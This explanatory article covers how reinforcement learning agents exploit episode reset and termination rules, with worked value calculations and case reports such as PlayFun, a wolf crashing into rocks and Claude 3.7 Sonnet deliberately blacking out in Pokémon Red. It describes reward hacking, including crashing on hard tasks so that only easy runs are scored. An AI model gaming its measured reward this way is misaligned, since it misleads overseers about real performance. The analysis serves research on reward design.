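# Exploitation of reset and restart rules in reinforcement learning environments

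## How episodes end and restart, and what counts as exploiting the rules

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most training happens in short runs. A simulated robot walks until it falls over, or a game character plays until it dies, and then the software resets everything to a starting position for the next run. Designers usually choose the restart rules for convenience. The rules become a problem when restarting earns the program more reward than continuing, because the program can then learn to trigger a restart, if necessary by making itself fail.

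### A small game

In a simple example, a character starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor and moves one square left or right on each step. Square 2 has a coin worth 1 point, square 5 has a chest worth 10 points, and there is a pit to the left of square 1. The agent is the program that picks the moves. The environment consists of the corridor, the coin, the chest, the pit and the rules for what happens after a fall. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a move in each situation, such as "always go right", and the points are the reward. An episode is one run, from square 1 until the character takes the chest or falls. A reset returns the character and the coin to their starting positions.

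Training aims to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after it, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9. A character that walks straight to the chest collects 1 point on its first step, nothing on the next two and 10 points on the fourth, for a return of 1 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.29. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under "always go right", square 1 has a value of 8.29, and square 2, once the coin is gone, has a value of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

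Many learning algorithms calculate such numbers before a run ends. After the first step, they add the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the square the character has reached, which again gives 1 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.29. Using the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards not yet seen is called bootstrapping.

With bootstrapping, the treatment of endings strongly affects the values an agent learns. When the character falls into the pit, the update must include a value for what comes next. If that value is zero, no move in the game is worse than falling. If the character reappears on square 1 and its later points still count, the fall leads to a state worth at least 8.29, and the pit is a shortcut back to that square. A task in which rewards after a reset still count is a continuing task.

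### Why training uses resets

An agent cannot recover from some failures. The hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, cannot stand up after a fall, so without a reset it would spend the rest of its training on the floor. Resets also vary the agent's experience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the reason for imposing time limits even on tasks with no natural end: an agent that starts from many different states is less likely to settle on a policy that suits only a fraction of them.

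In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) measured how much training depends on resets. They trained four standard algorithms without resets on five simulated-robot tasks in which the robot can in principle recover from any bad position. They then repeated the training with random resets, at probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per step. Overall, the random resets led to significantly better policies.

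Records of the robots' positions suggested two reasons why they learned poorly without resets. A humanoid learning to stand up spent long periods stuck around one poor position because it explored too weakly to escape, whereas a random reset would have moved it elsewhere. In a snake-like swimming robot, the angle of the front segment drifted from 0 to about −50 radians in the first million steps, so the agent kept receiving readings unlike any it had seen before. When the researchers wrapped that angle to a single turn without changing the physics, three of the four algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608%. Resets had prevented this problem by keeping the agent near its starting position. Removing resets to close a loophole can therefore make learning much harder.

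### How an episode can end

Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between agents and environments, separates two kinds of ending that its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, blurred. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. No further reward counts, so the value after termination is zero. Truncation is a cutoff imposed from outside, usually by a time limit. The agent could have kept collecting reward, so the algorithm bootstraps from an estimate of the last state's value.

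Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent loses nothing by crashing just after the line, so it should ignore that risk. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

A time limit can be part of the task or only a convenience for training. When the task is to do as much as possible in a fixed period, Pardo and colleagues treat the limit as part of it and show the agent how much time remains. A hopper trained this way learned to throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which gained it some extra distance. When the limit is only a training convenience, they bootstrap at the cutoff. With bootstrapping, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

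In video games, a training episode can end before the game does. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use as a testbed, in which an episode begins when the game resets and often ends when the player loses the last life. But the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an influential game-playing program from 2015, ended its training episodes at every lost life. The Stable-Baselines3 software library offers the same arrangement, documented in *Atari Wrappers*. The learning algorithm receives an end-of-episode signal after each lost life, but the game resets only at a true game over.

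Treating a lost life as terminal sets the value of everything after it to zero. That value is wrong, since the player goes on scoring with the next life, but the rule can still help training. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, reimplemented DQN and trained it with and without this rule. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, scores rose much faster with the rule. In Seaquest, a more complex game, they were better throughout. The rule effectively trains the agent to avoid losing a life at all costs. Roderick and colleagues thought this reasonable because they found it "difficult to imagine situations where the optimal policy would be to lose a life", but researchers have since reported agents that profit from losing one.

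Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only at game over, partly because only certain games have a count of lives. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a Google research framework, adopts the same default and repeats another objection, that an agent whose training episodes end with each lost life cannot learn the true consequences of losing one. Those consequences can include an advantage, which an agent trained until game over can discover but one that treats future reward as zero after every death cannot.

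The agent may also be able to request a reset itself. Wan and colleagues describe a house-cleaning robot that asks someone to put it back on its charging dock when it gets trapped in cables. In their simulations, they gave the agent one extra action, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the probability of a reset on that step. A designer can discourage needless requests with a reset cost, which is a penalty for each reset.

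### Four ways a restart can pay

A restart rule can reward failure in four ways, each shown here with an invented case.

- It stops further losses. If every step in a corridor costs 1 point and a chest worth 5 points stands ten steps away, a character that jumps into the pit on its first step loses 1 point, and one that walks to the chest ends up 5 points down.
- It lets the agent collect the same rewards again. If each fall puts an easy coin back on its square, a character can alternate between the coin and the pit for as long as the game runs and never face the guarded chest.
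- It moves the agent somewhere useful. A delivery robot at the far end of a warehouse tips itself over, because the staff carry every fallen robot back to the loading bay, where the next parcel is waiting.
- It makes a bad attempt not count. A chess program crashes whenever it is about to lose, and keeps a perfect record because the organizers score only finished games.

These benefits depend on different parts of the set-up. An agent can stop its losses by ending the episode even under a plain termination, because this doesn't require any later rewards to count. Collecting the same reward repeatedly or restarting in a more useful place helps only if rewards after the restart count towards the agent's return, either because the task is continuing or because losing a life does not end the episode. Any gain from a discarded attempt comes from the trainers leaving the run out of the training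 update or the score because of how it ended, whatever the rewards inside the run. Whether failing is better than carrying on depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and any penalty for resetting.

### Restart rules and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting high measured reward without doing what the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for much the same thing. One of their examples is a robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to flip the block upside down instead of stacking it.

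The reward is at fault in that example, but a restart rule can cause problems even when the reward is sensible, such as a point for a coin, because of what the environment does after a failure. Krakovna and colleagues' account covers this too, because they count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. They also observe that the mistaken assumptions behind such failures are often details that never occurred to the designer. An example is the assumption that nobody would fall into the pit on purpose.

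Whether a given restart is a hack depends on what the designer wanted. The cleaning robot that asks to be returned to its dock when it is stuck uses the reset as intended. If it asked whenever it faced a long drive back, most owners would call that a fault, even though the mechanism is the same. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish an unwelcome loophole from a welcome novel solution. They add that the distinction hardly matters to someone who is only testing learning algorithms, since an agent that finds the loophole has done what the algorithm was built to do. It does matter to someone who needs the agent to complete the intended task.

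### Deliberate failure, tolerated failure and lack of skill

A failure is deliberate if the policy causes it because what follows yields more reward than carrying on. The term doesn't imply awareness. Good evidence that failures are deliberate has three parts: they cluster where a restart is beneficial rather than where the game is hard, they disappear after retraining under rules that remove the benefit, and the agent can avoid them. In the corridor example, suppose the character begins every run beside the pit, walks away to fetch the coin, and only then returns to jump in. This shows that it can avoid the pit and that it times its jumps to follow collecting the coin. If it also stops jumping after retraining under rules where a fall no longer restores the coin, the jumps were almost certainly deliberate.

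None of these signs is enough on its own to show exploitation. The hopper's final lunge is well timed, and other hoppers show that the fall is avoidable, but the episode is about to end whatever the robot does. The fall gains the robot distance but does not give it a restart.

Tolerated failure, where the agent gains nothing from failing but accepts the risk in order to play faster, is harder to separate. Pardo and colleagues built a small example in which a car is stuck in a slow queue. At each step, staying in line moves the car forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking raises that to 80% but carries a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit, so the agent has no reason to seek a collision, but when time is short it is still better off overtaking.

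Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robots. They trained a humanoid with soft actor-critic in two ways, one counting rewards received after a reset and the other ignoring them. Over 10,000 steps, the first version fell and reset about 164 times on average and the second between one and two times, but the first earned 8.01 points of reward per step and the second 6.16. The researchers argue that aggressive movement gained more reward than the resets lost, which is plausible, though a count of falls cannot prove it.

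Raising the reset cost does not settle such a case, because a higher cost should reduce resets whether the robot seeks its falls or merely tolerates them. Resets did fall in most of Wan and colleagues' comparisons. A sharper test removes only the benefit of falling, so that the character still returns to square 1 but the coin does not reappear. Under this rule, the falls should stop if they served to restore the coin and continue if they were a side effect of haste.

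An agent may also fail because it plays badly, so a sudden rise in failures during training is weak evidence of any other cause. Roderick and colleagues note that a DQN agent can average more than 400 points in Breakout, then only about 200 after another large batch of learning. Missing information can also produce failures that look perverse. In a grid puzzle by Pardo and colleagues, an agent had three moves per episode but could not observe how much time remained. It kept heading for goals it had no time to reach, losing a point with every move, when it could have stood still without penalty. The return helps to tell these cases apart. A policy that fails deliberately gets a higher return by failing than it would by continuing, whereas the DQN agent and the grid agent got lower returns.

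## When failing is the best policy

Whether a policy gains by failing depends on two numbers, the return from failing now and the return from carrying on. Failing is the better choice in a given state when

r_fail + γV_next > V_continue

Here r_fail is the reward on the step where the agent fails, with any penalty for failing or resetting already subtracted. V_next is the value of what follows, and V_continue is the agent's expected return if it carries on. After a termination, V_next is zero. If the return includes rewards after the reset, V_next equals V_start, the value of the starting state. If the agent needs k steps to fail and get back to the start, γᵏ replaces γ.

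Suppose a guard now stands in front of the chest in the corridor game. The character gets past him with probability q, and being caught ends the game for good. When the character is on square 2 with the coin, trying for the chest is worth 8.1q. The alternative is to step back to square 1 and then into the pit. If falling ends the episode, this is worth nothing, so the character should try for the chest however small q is. If falling restarts the game and later points count, the character can collect one coin every three steps, which makes square 1 worth 1/(1 − 0.9³) = 3.69 at each restart. The restart is two steps away from square 2, so falling is worth 0.81 × 3.69 = 2.99. Falling is therefore better than trying for the chest when q is below about 37%.

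If failure is treated as a termination, failing is better only in states where the agent's expected return from continuing is worse than the penalty for failing. If rewards after the reset also count, failing can be better in any state that is worth less than a fresh start. An agent that has just collected all the easy rewards is often in such a state, so one would expect deliberate failures to come soon after a success.

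V_continue also depends on skill, so the inequality can hold for a beginner but not for an expert in the same position. Because a learning algorithm's estimates are based on what the agent can do so far, the algorithm can settle on failing even though a better policy exists.

### Stopping losses

Suppose a task has a penalty of 0.1 points per step. An attempt lasts 20 steps and earns a 10-point reward with probability p, while crashing immediately loses 1 point and ends the episode. Without discounting, an attempt is worth 10p − 2 points on average and a crash is worth −1, so crashing is better when p is below 0.1. A beginner that succeeds once in fifty attempts loses an average of 1.8 points per attempt, so it learns to crash. An agent that succeeded half the time would gain an average of 3 points per attempt.

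Crashing keeps the agent from getting the practice that would raise p. An agent that crashes on its first step gets no experience of the other 19. It can reach them only through random exploration, if it happens to make enough random moves in a row without crashing.

The calculation also predicts when crashes should occur. Suppose that p stays at 0.05 throughout an attempt. After k steps, the agent has already incurred the penalties for those steps, and finishing would add another 0.1 × (20 − k). Crashing has a higher expected return than finishing only during the first five steps. If the agent discovers partway through that it cannot succeed, crashing is better as long as more than ten steps remain.

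Discounting can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99, the threshold for p falls only from 0.1 to 0.099. With γ = 0.9, the later step penalties shrink so much that even an attempt with no chance of success loses only 0.88 points. This is less than the crash penalty, so crashing is never the best policy.

Now suppose that each crash restarts the task and rewards after the restart still count. An agent that crashes on every step loses 1 point per step, while one that keeps trying without success loses 0.1, so the agent no longer has an incentive to crash.

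### Repeating rewards

In a game with two levels, an agent can score more by dying on purpose. Suppose level 1 gives 100 points in 50 steps, while level 2 goes on indefinitely and gives 1 point per step at the agent's current skill. Dying and getting back to the start of level 1 takes 10 steps. If no rewards counted after death, an agent on level 2 would keep playing, because 1 point per step is better than nothing. If later rewards do count, it can repeatedly clear level 1 and die, which earns 100 points every 60 steps, or about 1.67 per step. An agent playing the Atari game Road Runner has behaved in much this way.

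A penalty of c points per reset lowers the reward from repeating to (100 − c)/60 per step. When c is above 40, this falls below 1 point per step, and staying on level 2 becomes the better choice. Staying would also be better for an agent skilled enough to earn 2 points per step there, but this agent never stays long enough to improve.

These figures are based on average reward per step, which suits a γ very close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and the level 1 points spread evenly over its 50 steps, a reset penalty of about 26 is already enough to deter deliberate deaths, because the agent receives the penalty immediately and the points later. With γ = 0.9, no penalty is needed, because the ten steps without reward after each death already outweigh the benefit of dying.

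Counting rewards after a reset has opposite effects in the two examples. It removes the incentive to crash in a task with many penalties, but creates an incentive to die in a game with easy points at the start. A designer therefore has to look at the rewards before choosing how to treat the end of an episode.

### Discarding bad attempts

Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. An agent that attempts everything succeeds half the time. If the scoring leaves out runs that crash, and the agent crashes on every hard task, its measured success rate rises to 0.9 because only the easy tasks are counted. But the agent now solves 45 out of every 100 tasks instead of 50.

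The inequality also covers this case, because leaving a run out of an average has the same effect as replacing it with one that scores the average of the rest. V_next is therefore the average success rate of the finished runs. For an agent that attempts everything, that average is 0.5, so the agent can raise its average by not finishing a hard task with a 0.1 chance of success.

Discarding hard tasks raises the average success rate on the rest, which makes more tasks worth discarding. If there are five equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the agent gains by discarding the two hardest kinds. The average then rises to 0.7, so the 0.5 tasks become worth discarding. Discarding those raises it to 0.8, so the 0.7 tasks become worth discarding too. The agent ends with a measured success rate of 0.9 but solves only 18 of every 100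 tasks, down from 50.

This works only if the agent can recognise a hard task before finishing the run. If the scorers counted each crash as a failure, crashing on the hard tasks would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.45. A training signal that averages only over surviving runs can reward crashing in the same way, although the effect on the gradient depends on the algorithm.

### Adding a constant to every reward

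Designers often penalize an agent slightly for each step so that it finishes quickly. In the crashing example, that penalty causes the problem. Without it, an attempt is worth 10p, which is never negative, so the agent has no reason to crash and lose 1 point.

A step cost is one case of adding a constant b to every reward. Over an episode of N steps, this changes the return by

b + γb + … + γᴺ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

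If the agent cannot affect the episode length N, adding a constant b to every reward changes the return equally for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. If the agent can end the episode by failing, a negative b favours short episodes and a positive b favours long ones. In a continuing task, the shift adds b/(1 − γ) to the return whatever the agent does. Wan and colleagues shifted rewards only in continuing tasks because doing so in an episodic task would have changed the problem.

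A positive constant reward can also cause problems. The simulated hopper receives a bonus for every step it stays upright. When Pardo and colleagues trained one without discounting and without showing it how much time remained, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, a mathematically idealized agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, and these may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected return, death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where the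 reward is always 0. Towers and colleagues describe such a state as the usual way to represent termination.

Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Both proofs use the fact that death has a value of exactly zero, which is less than any positive value and greater than any negative one. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, even though the differences between rewards stay the same.

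Martin and colleagues also consider agents that have to learn about their environment. AIXI cannot learn from its own death, because its history only includes events it survived. Each risk it survives increases its estimate of how safe its environment is. In training with resets, by contrast, the learning algorithm keeps running after each failure, so it can estimate the value of failing quite accurately.

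They tentatively propose using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, which might stop it from improving itself further. They concede that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be dangerous.

### Shaping rewards and terminal states

Designers also use reward shaping, which adds rewards that vary from state to state to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This can backfire even without a reset. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a reward for touching the ball. The agent may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

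Ng, Harada and Russell found a remedy in 1999. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses reward when it moves back, so circling brings no net benefit. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve optimal policies.

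The guarantee can fail when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the extra rewards over an episode that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N. Each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with equal discounting, so these terms cancel. What remains is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

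The agent cannot influence the potential of the starting state, but its actions determine where and when the episode ends, and so they affect γᴺΦ(s_N). Shaping can therefore lead the agent to prefer the wrong ending.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the agent gets a shaped reward of 1,000γ for moving to the first and 100 + 10γ for moving to the second. It therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which is true of practically every discount factor in use.

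His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. For example, a walking robot's potential might be the distance it has covered. If the robot falls after 10 metres and the final state keeps its potential of 10, the robot keeps the shaping reward for those metres. Setting the final potential to zero takes that reward back on the last step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the rule similarly, noting that shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the following step, which a terminal state does not have.

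The method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule by leaving terminal potentials above zero, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. Other designers may break it by accident. When software learns the potential from data, nothing ensures that terminal potentials are zero, so the programmer has to impose the condition, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

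Grześ applies the rule to time limits as well as to terminal states. This is correct for an algorithm that assigns a value of zero when time runs out. An algorithm that bootstraps at the time limit needs the ordinary potential instead, because its estimate for the last state already has that potential subtracted. In a continuing task, the jump back to the start should carry its own shaping reward, γΦ(s₀) − Φ(s). If the software omits it, the walking robot earns the shaping reward for the same stretch of ground again after every fall.

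Even correct shaping can produce odd intermediate rewards. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes an agent that fetches coffee and should not break any decorations, since breaking one ends the episode. An algorithm computes potentials that are negative for the non-terminal states, so ending the episode in any way brings an immediate bonus. Breaking a decoration earns 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards.

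Delivering the coffee is still the best policy because waiting earns a bonus too. Each idle step before the agent has the coffee earns it 0.09. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as breaking a decoration. But an untrained agent may well discover the bonus for breaking things long before it completes a delivery.

Shaping theory also explains why a constant matters. Adding b to every reward is the same as giving every state, including terminal ones, a potential of −b/(1 − γ). The terminal potential is then not zero, so the guarantee does not apply.

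Shaping that follows the rule preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is to fail. In the two-level game, no potential can make dying after level 1 worse than playing on, so a designer who wants the agent to play on has to change the task.

### How large a failure penalty must be

One such change is to charge a penalty P for each failure. Suppose that all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. No discounted return can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), a bound that Grześ also uses. An agent that fails now can therefore expect at most r_max/(1 − γ) − P. An agent that carries on and never fails collects at least r_min/(1 − γ). Carrying on is better whenever

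P > (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 100, which is the return of an agent that earns the maximum reward on every step forever.

The formula requires two conditions. First, the agent must be able to avoid failure indefinitely. If it is bound to fail eventually, waiting only postpones the penalty, and failing early may still be the better policy. Second, if failure terminates the episode, the range of rewards must include zero, because that is what the agent receives afterwards. For example, if every reward lies between −2 and −1, the formula gives 100, but an agent facing −2 per step forever would accept a penalty of almost 199 to escape. Including zero in the range raises the result to 200, which is enough.

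Most tasks need a much smaller penalty than the formula gives, because it assumes the best possible future after a failure and the worst possible future without one. In the two-level game, rewards range from 0 to 2 per step, so the formula gives 200, but a reset penalty of about 26 is enough at the same discount factor. In the crashing example, the formula gives 1,010, but a penalty of about 1.8 would make even a hopeless attempt preferable to a crash.

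A penalty of that size can do harm because it also applies to accidents. With a penalty of 100, a move with a 1% risk of falling loses an expected 1 point, which is as much as the best possible reward for a step. Standing still may then be the safest option for an agent that is still learning to walk. The penalty would also discourage failures that a designer would accept in return for, for example, a faster robot.

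Large numbers also make values harder to estimate. A neural network that must represent values between −100 and 100 may miss a difference of 0.1 between two moves. Wan and colleagues describe a related problem with reward offsets, where errors in estimating a large value shared by all states hide the small differences that should guide the agent.

They tested this by adding 100 to every reward in continuing tasks, where the change should not matter. In five robot-running tasks with automatic resets, the margin by which trained agents beat random behaviour shrank by between 21% and 137%. A drop of more than 100% means the agents did worse than random. This is only indirect evidence about penalties, because penalties affect only some steps. In a more direct comparison, raising the reset cost from 1 to 100 lowered a four-legged robot's rewards under three of the four algorithms.

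A large penalty may also have less effect than the designer intends. Wan and colleagues note that Atari training programs commonly replace each reward with its sign, so that every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. A penalty of 100 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The same conversion reduces a 100-point bonus to 1 point, which can create or remove an incentive to repeat a level. To check whether failing is the best policy, a designer should therefore use the rewards the learning algorithm receives rather than those shown on the screen.

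### How the benefit of a restart reaches the learner

An agent can learn to exploit a restart only if the reward that follows it enters the training calculation. In many algorithms, this depends on one term. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm adjusts its estimate towards

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is 1 if the move ended the episode and 0 otherwise. Setting d to 1 removes everything that comes after. Standard practice, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to set d to 1 at terminations and 0 at time limits. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices in training simulated robots to move, found that the treatment of time limits affects the final policy. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

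Programs that train until game over leave d at 0 after each lost life, so the value of dying includes whatever the next life is likely to score. A designer can also include later rewards deliberately by treating the task as continuing. The algorithm then adjusts its estimate for a fall towards r_fail + γV_start. Wan and colleagues did this in their robot tasks and subtracted 10 points for each reset. Pardo and colleagues cite a 2017 proposal by White to join episodes into one continuing task and let the discount factor vary at the boundary. A factor of 0 there ends the task, the usual γ makes it fully continuing, and a value in between gives the next episode partial weight.

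*Stochastic Decision Horizons* uses a similar factor inside an episode. Each violation of a safety constraint reduces the weight of all later rewards, but the simulation continues. As in the crashing example, the effect depends on whether the later rewards are positive or negative. Reducing their weight deters violations if they are positive, but makes violations attractive if they are negative, unless another part of the method prevents this.

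A coding error can also add the benefit of restarting to the learner's estimates. Suppose the software restarts the game automatically and returns the first state of the new episode in place of the last state of the old one. If the program sets d to 1, the error is harmless because the formula multiplies the new state's value by zero. If the program treats the fall as a time limit, or fails to record the ending, it adds γV_start to the value of falling. The agent then learns as though the task were continuing, whatever the designer intended.

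Pardo and colleagues observed value leaking in a different way, in the grid puzzle whose agent could not see how much time remained. The agent correctly learned values of 49 and 19 for the squares next to the two goals. Bootstrapping then spread value from those squares to others too far away for the agent to reach a goal in time, because the agent sometimes visited the same square with enough time left and sometimes without. Methods that add up the actual rewards of a complete episode, rather than using estimates, avoid this leak. They would still credit a fall with points earned in the next episode if the program failed to keep the two episodes' records separate.

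In the corridor game with the guard, an error of this kind would show up as a mismatch between the log and the agent's estimates. The designer intends each fall to end the episode, so the log records many short episodes worth 1 point each. But the agent's estimate for square 1 settles at 3.69, more than any of those episodes earned.

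## Case reports of agents that fail on purpose in games

Several people have described game-playing programs that seem to fail on purpose. The best report comes from a programmer who published his program and explained how it makes decisions. Others come from viewers of a live stream or from a newsletter's summary of a news article, and are harder to check.

### PlayFun's cheap deaths

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games. Murphy presented the paper on 1 April at a humorous computer-science conference, but the program is real, and he released its code and videos of its play.

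PlayFun runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and reload the game at any moment. It searches for button presses that lead to good positions rather than using reinforcement learning, but it still has an objective to maximize, so it faces the same choice between failing and carrying on.

PlayFun treats a rise in certain memory values as winning. A companion program chooses these values using a short recording of Murphy playing the game. It searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tend to rise during the recording, such as the score or the character's position. It also finds combinations in which one value takes priority over another, so moving from World 1-4 to World 2-1 in Super Mario Bros. counts as progress even though the second number falls.

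To choose its moves, PlayFun keeps 40 candidate sequences of button presses, each 50 to 800 frames long (up to about 13 seconds of play at 60 frames per second). In each round, it tries possible next moves of 10 frames, runs all the candidate sequences from each resulting position, and commits to the move with the most promising outcomes.

In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur called Bub clears caves of monsters by trapping them in bubbles. PlayFun began by wasting Bub's lives. According to Murphy, the program treated dying as a fast way to reach the corner of the screen, because Bub soon reappears there after he dies. He calls this a common theme in games where characters reappear quickly.

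On Bub's last life, PlayFun played more carefully. In one dangerous position it paused the game for about a thousand frames, until its search found a promising sequence, and then killed three monsters in quick succession. This suggests that lack of skill does not fully explain the earlier deaths. However, it does not show whether PlayFun favored those deaths or just gave little weight to avoiding them, because the last death ends the game as well as bringing no return to the corner. A program that gave little weight to avoiding death while it had lives left would also play more carefully when the next death would end the game.

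A similar case occurred in Super Mario Bros., where Mario finished World 1-2 cleanly and then immediately jumped into the first pit in World 1-3. Murphy believes this was the best option PlayFun had found. Dying moved Mario back by only one screen, the objective did not count lives, and the other candidate sequences were probably making little progress. He adds that the level probably needs a larger search, which might have found a way across. If so, the jump was the best option only because PlayFun was not good enough at the level. He suspects the same cause when the hero of Adventure Island jumps into holes.

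How far ahead the program looks also matters. After a fatal mistake, the game's memory changes little until the character reappears, so a candidate sequence that stops before then includes neither the harm nor any benefit of dying. Murphy notes that the longest sequences must extend past this delay for PlayFun to avoid death properly. By the same reasoning, PlayFun needs sequences that long to detect that dying takes Bub to the corner.

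PlayFun also died in ways that gained it nothing. In Pac-Man, it ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left because none of its candidate sequences reached a dot. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly, paused just before the piece that would have ended the game, and never resumed.

### The wolf and the footballer

A case from China closely resembles the crashing example in the previous section. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, reports that researchers trained a simulated wolf to catch sheep. The wolf earned 10 points for a catch, lost 1 point for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 points for every second it took. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into a rock, which ended its life, instead of hunting.

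With these rewards, a wolf that crashes immediately scores higher than one that chases for more than ten seconds and catches nothing. ChinAI gives this explanation, but one of the designers, who uses the name Sdust, said the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf eventually learned to catch the sheep. The two explanations are compatible, because crashing is better only for a wolf that rarely catches a sheep. The wolf's later success suggests that it still chased sheep often enough to improve.

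However, a wolf that hit rocks because it steered badly would also improve with practice. To tell these explanations apart, the designers could have trained a second wolf without the time penalty and compared the number of crashes. ChinAI's summary of the Chinese article mentions no such comparison, so the case is a plausible example of an agent crashing on purpose to avoid further penalties, but not strong evidence.

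A football example is even harder to assess. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of *Specification gaming*, maintains a public list of such behaviour, which she introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). In one entry, a simulated footballer kicked the ball out of play to get a better restart. The mechanism makes sense because players move for a throw-in or a corner, and their new positions may suit the attacker better. The match continues, so any later goal still counts.

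But a badly aimed shot also sends the ball out of play, so a short entry in a list cannot show that the footballer did it deliberately. Evidence for that would include how often it happened and whether the footballer scored more often after the restart than from open play.

### Blackouts in Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, the player travels between towns with a team of creatures that fight other creatures. If the whole team faints, the player "blacks out", loses half their money, and reappears at the last Pokémon Center they visited. The game continues from there, so apart from the money, the player mainly loses the distance covered since leaving the Center.

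In early 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red on a public live stream. Software gave the model annotated screenshots and some values from the game's memory. Claude wrote out its reasoning, chose button presses, and saved notes to files for later use. It got stuck around Mt. Moon, a cave on the way to Cerulean City, and repeatedly let its whole team faint in order to leave the cave.

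Viewers discussed the reasons in the comments on a post by Bradshaw (2025), *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*. One traced the problem to Route 4, a road that runs on both sides of Mt. Moon. Claude knew that Route 4 led to Cerulean City and concluded that it could get there from the near side without crossing Mt. Moon. Whenever it wandered into the cave, it thought it had taken a wrong turn. It would black out even after making good progress towards the exit, then search outside for a path that did not exist.

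According to another viewer, the strategy began when Claude blacked out in the cave by accident and recorded in its notes that it had cleared Mt. Moon and woken up on the far side. The Pokémon Center where it woke up was actually on the near side. The software included a critic, a component meant to catch Claude's mistakes, but it supported the false note. Claude then wrote itself a file on the blackout strategy and let its team faint at least eight times in a row.

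Claude was wrong about where the Pokémon Center was, but its blackouts never forced it to reconsider. It expected to wake up at the Center and did each time, so every blackout looked like a success. Claude could attribute its failure to find Cerulean City to not having searched hard enough.

Bradshaw and one commenter estimated that Claude took 68 or 69 hours to get through Mt. Moon. Another commenter attributed its eventual escape to the critic, which had finally detected that Claude was in a loop. It is hard to tell how much time the blackouts wasted. An earlier run that didn't use the strategy took slightly longer, because Claude was also poor at navigating and remembering dead ends.

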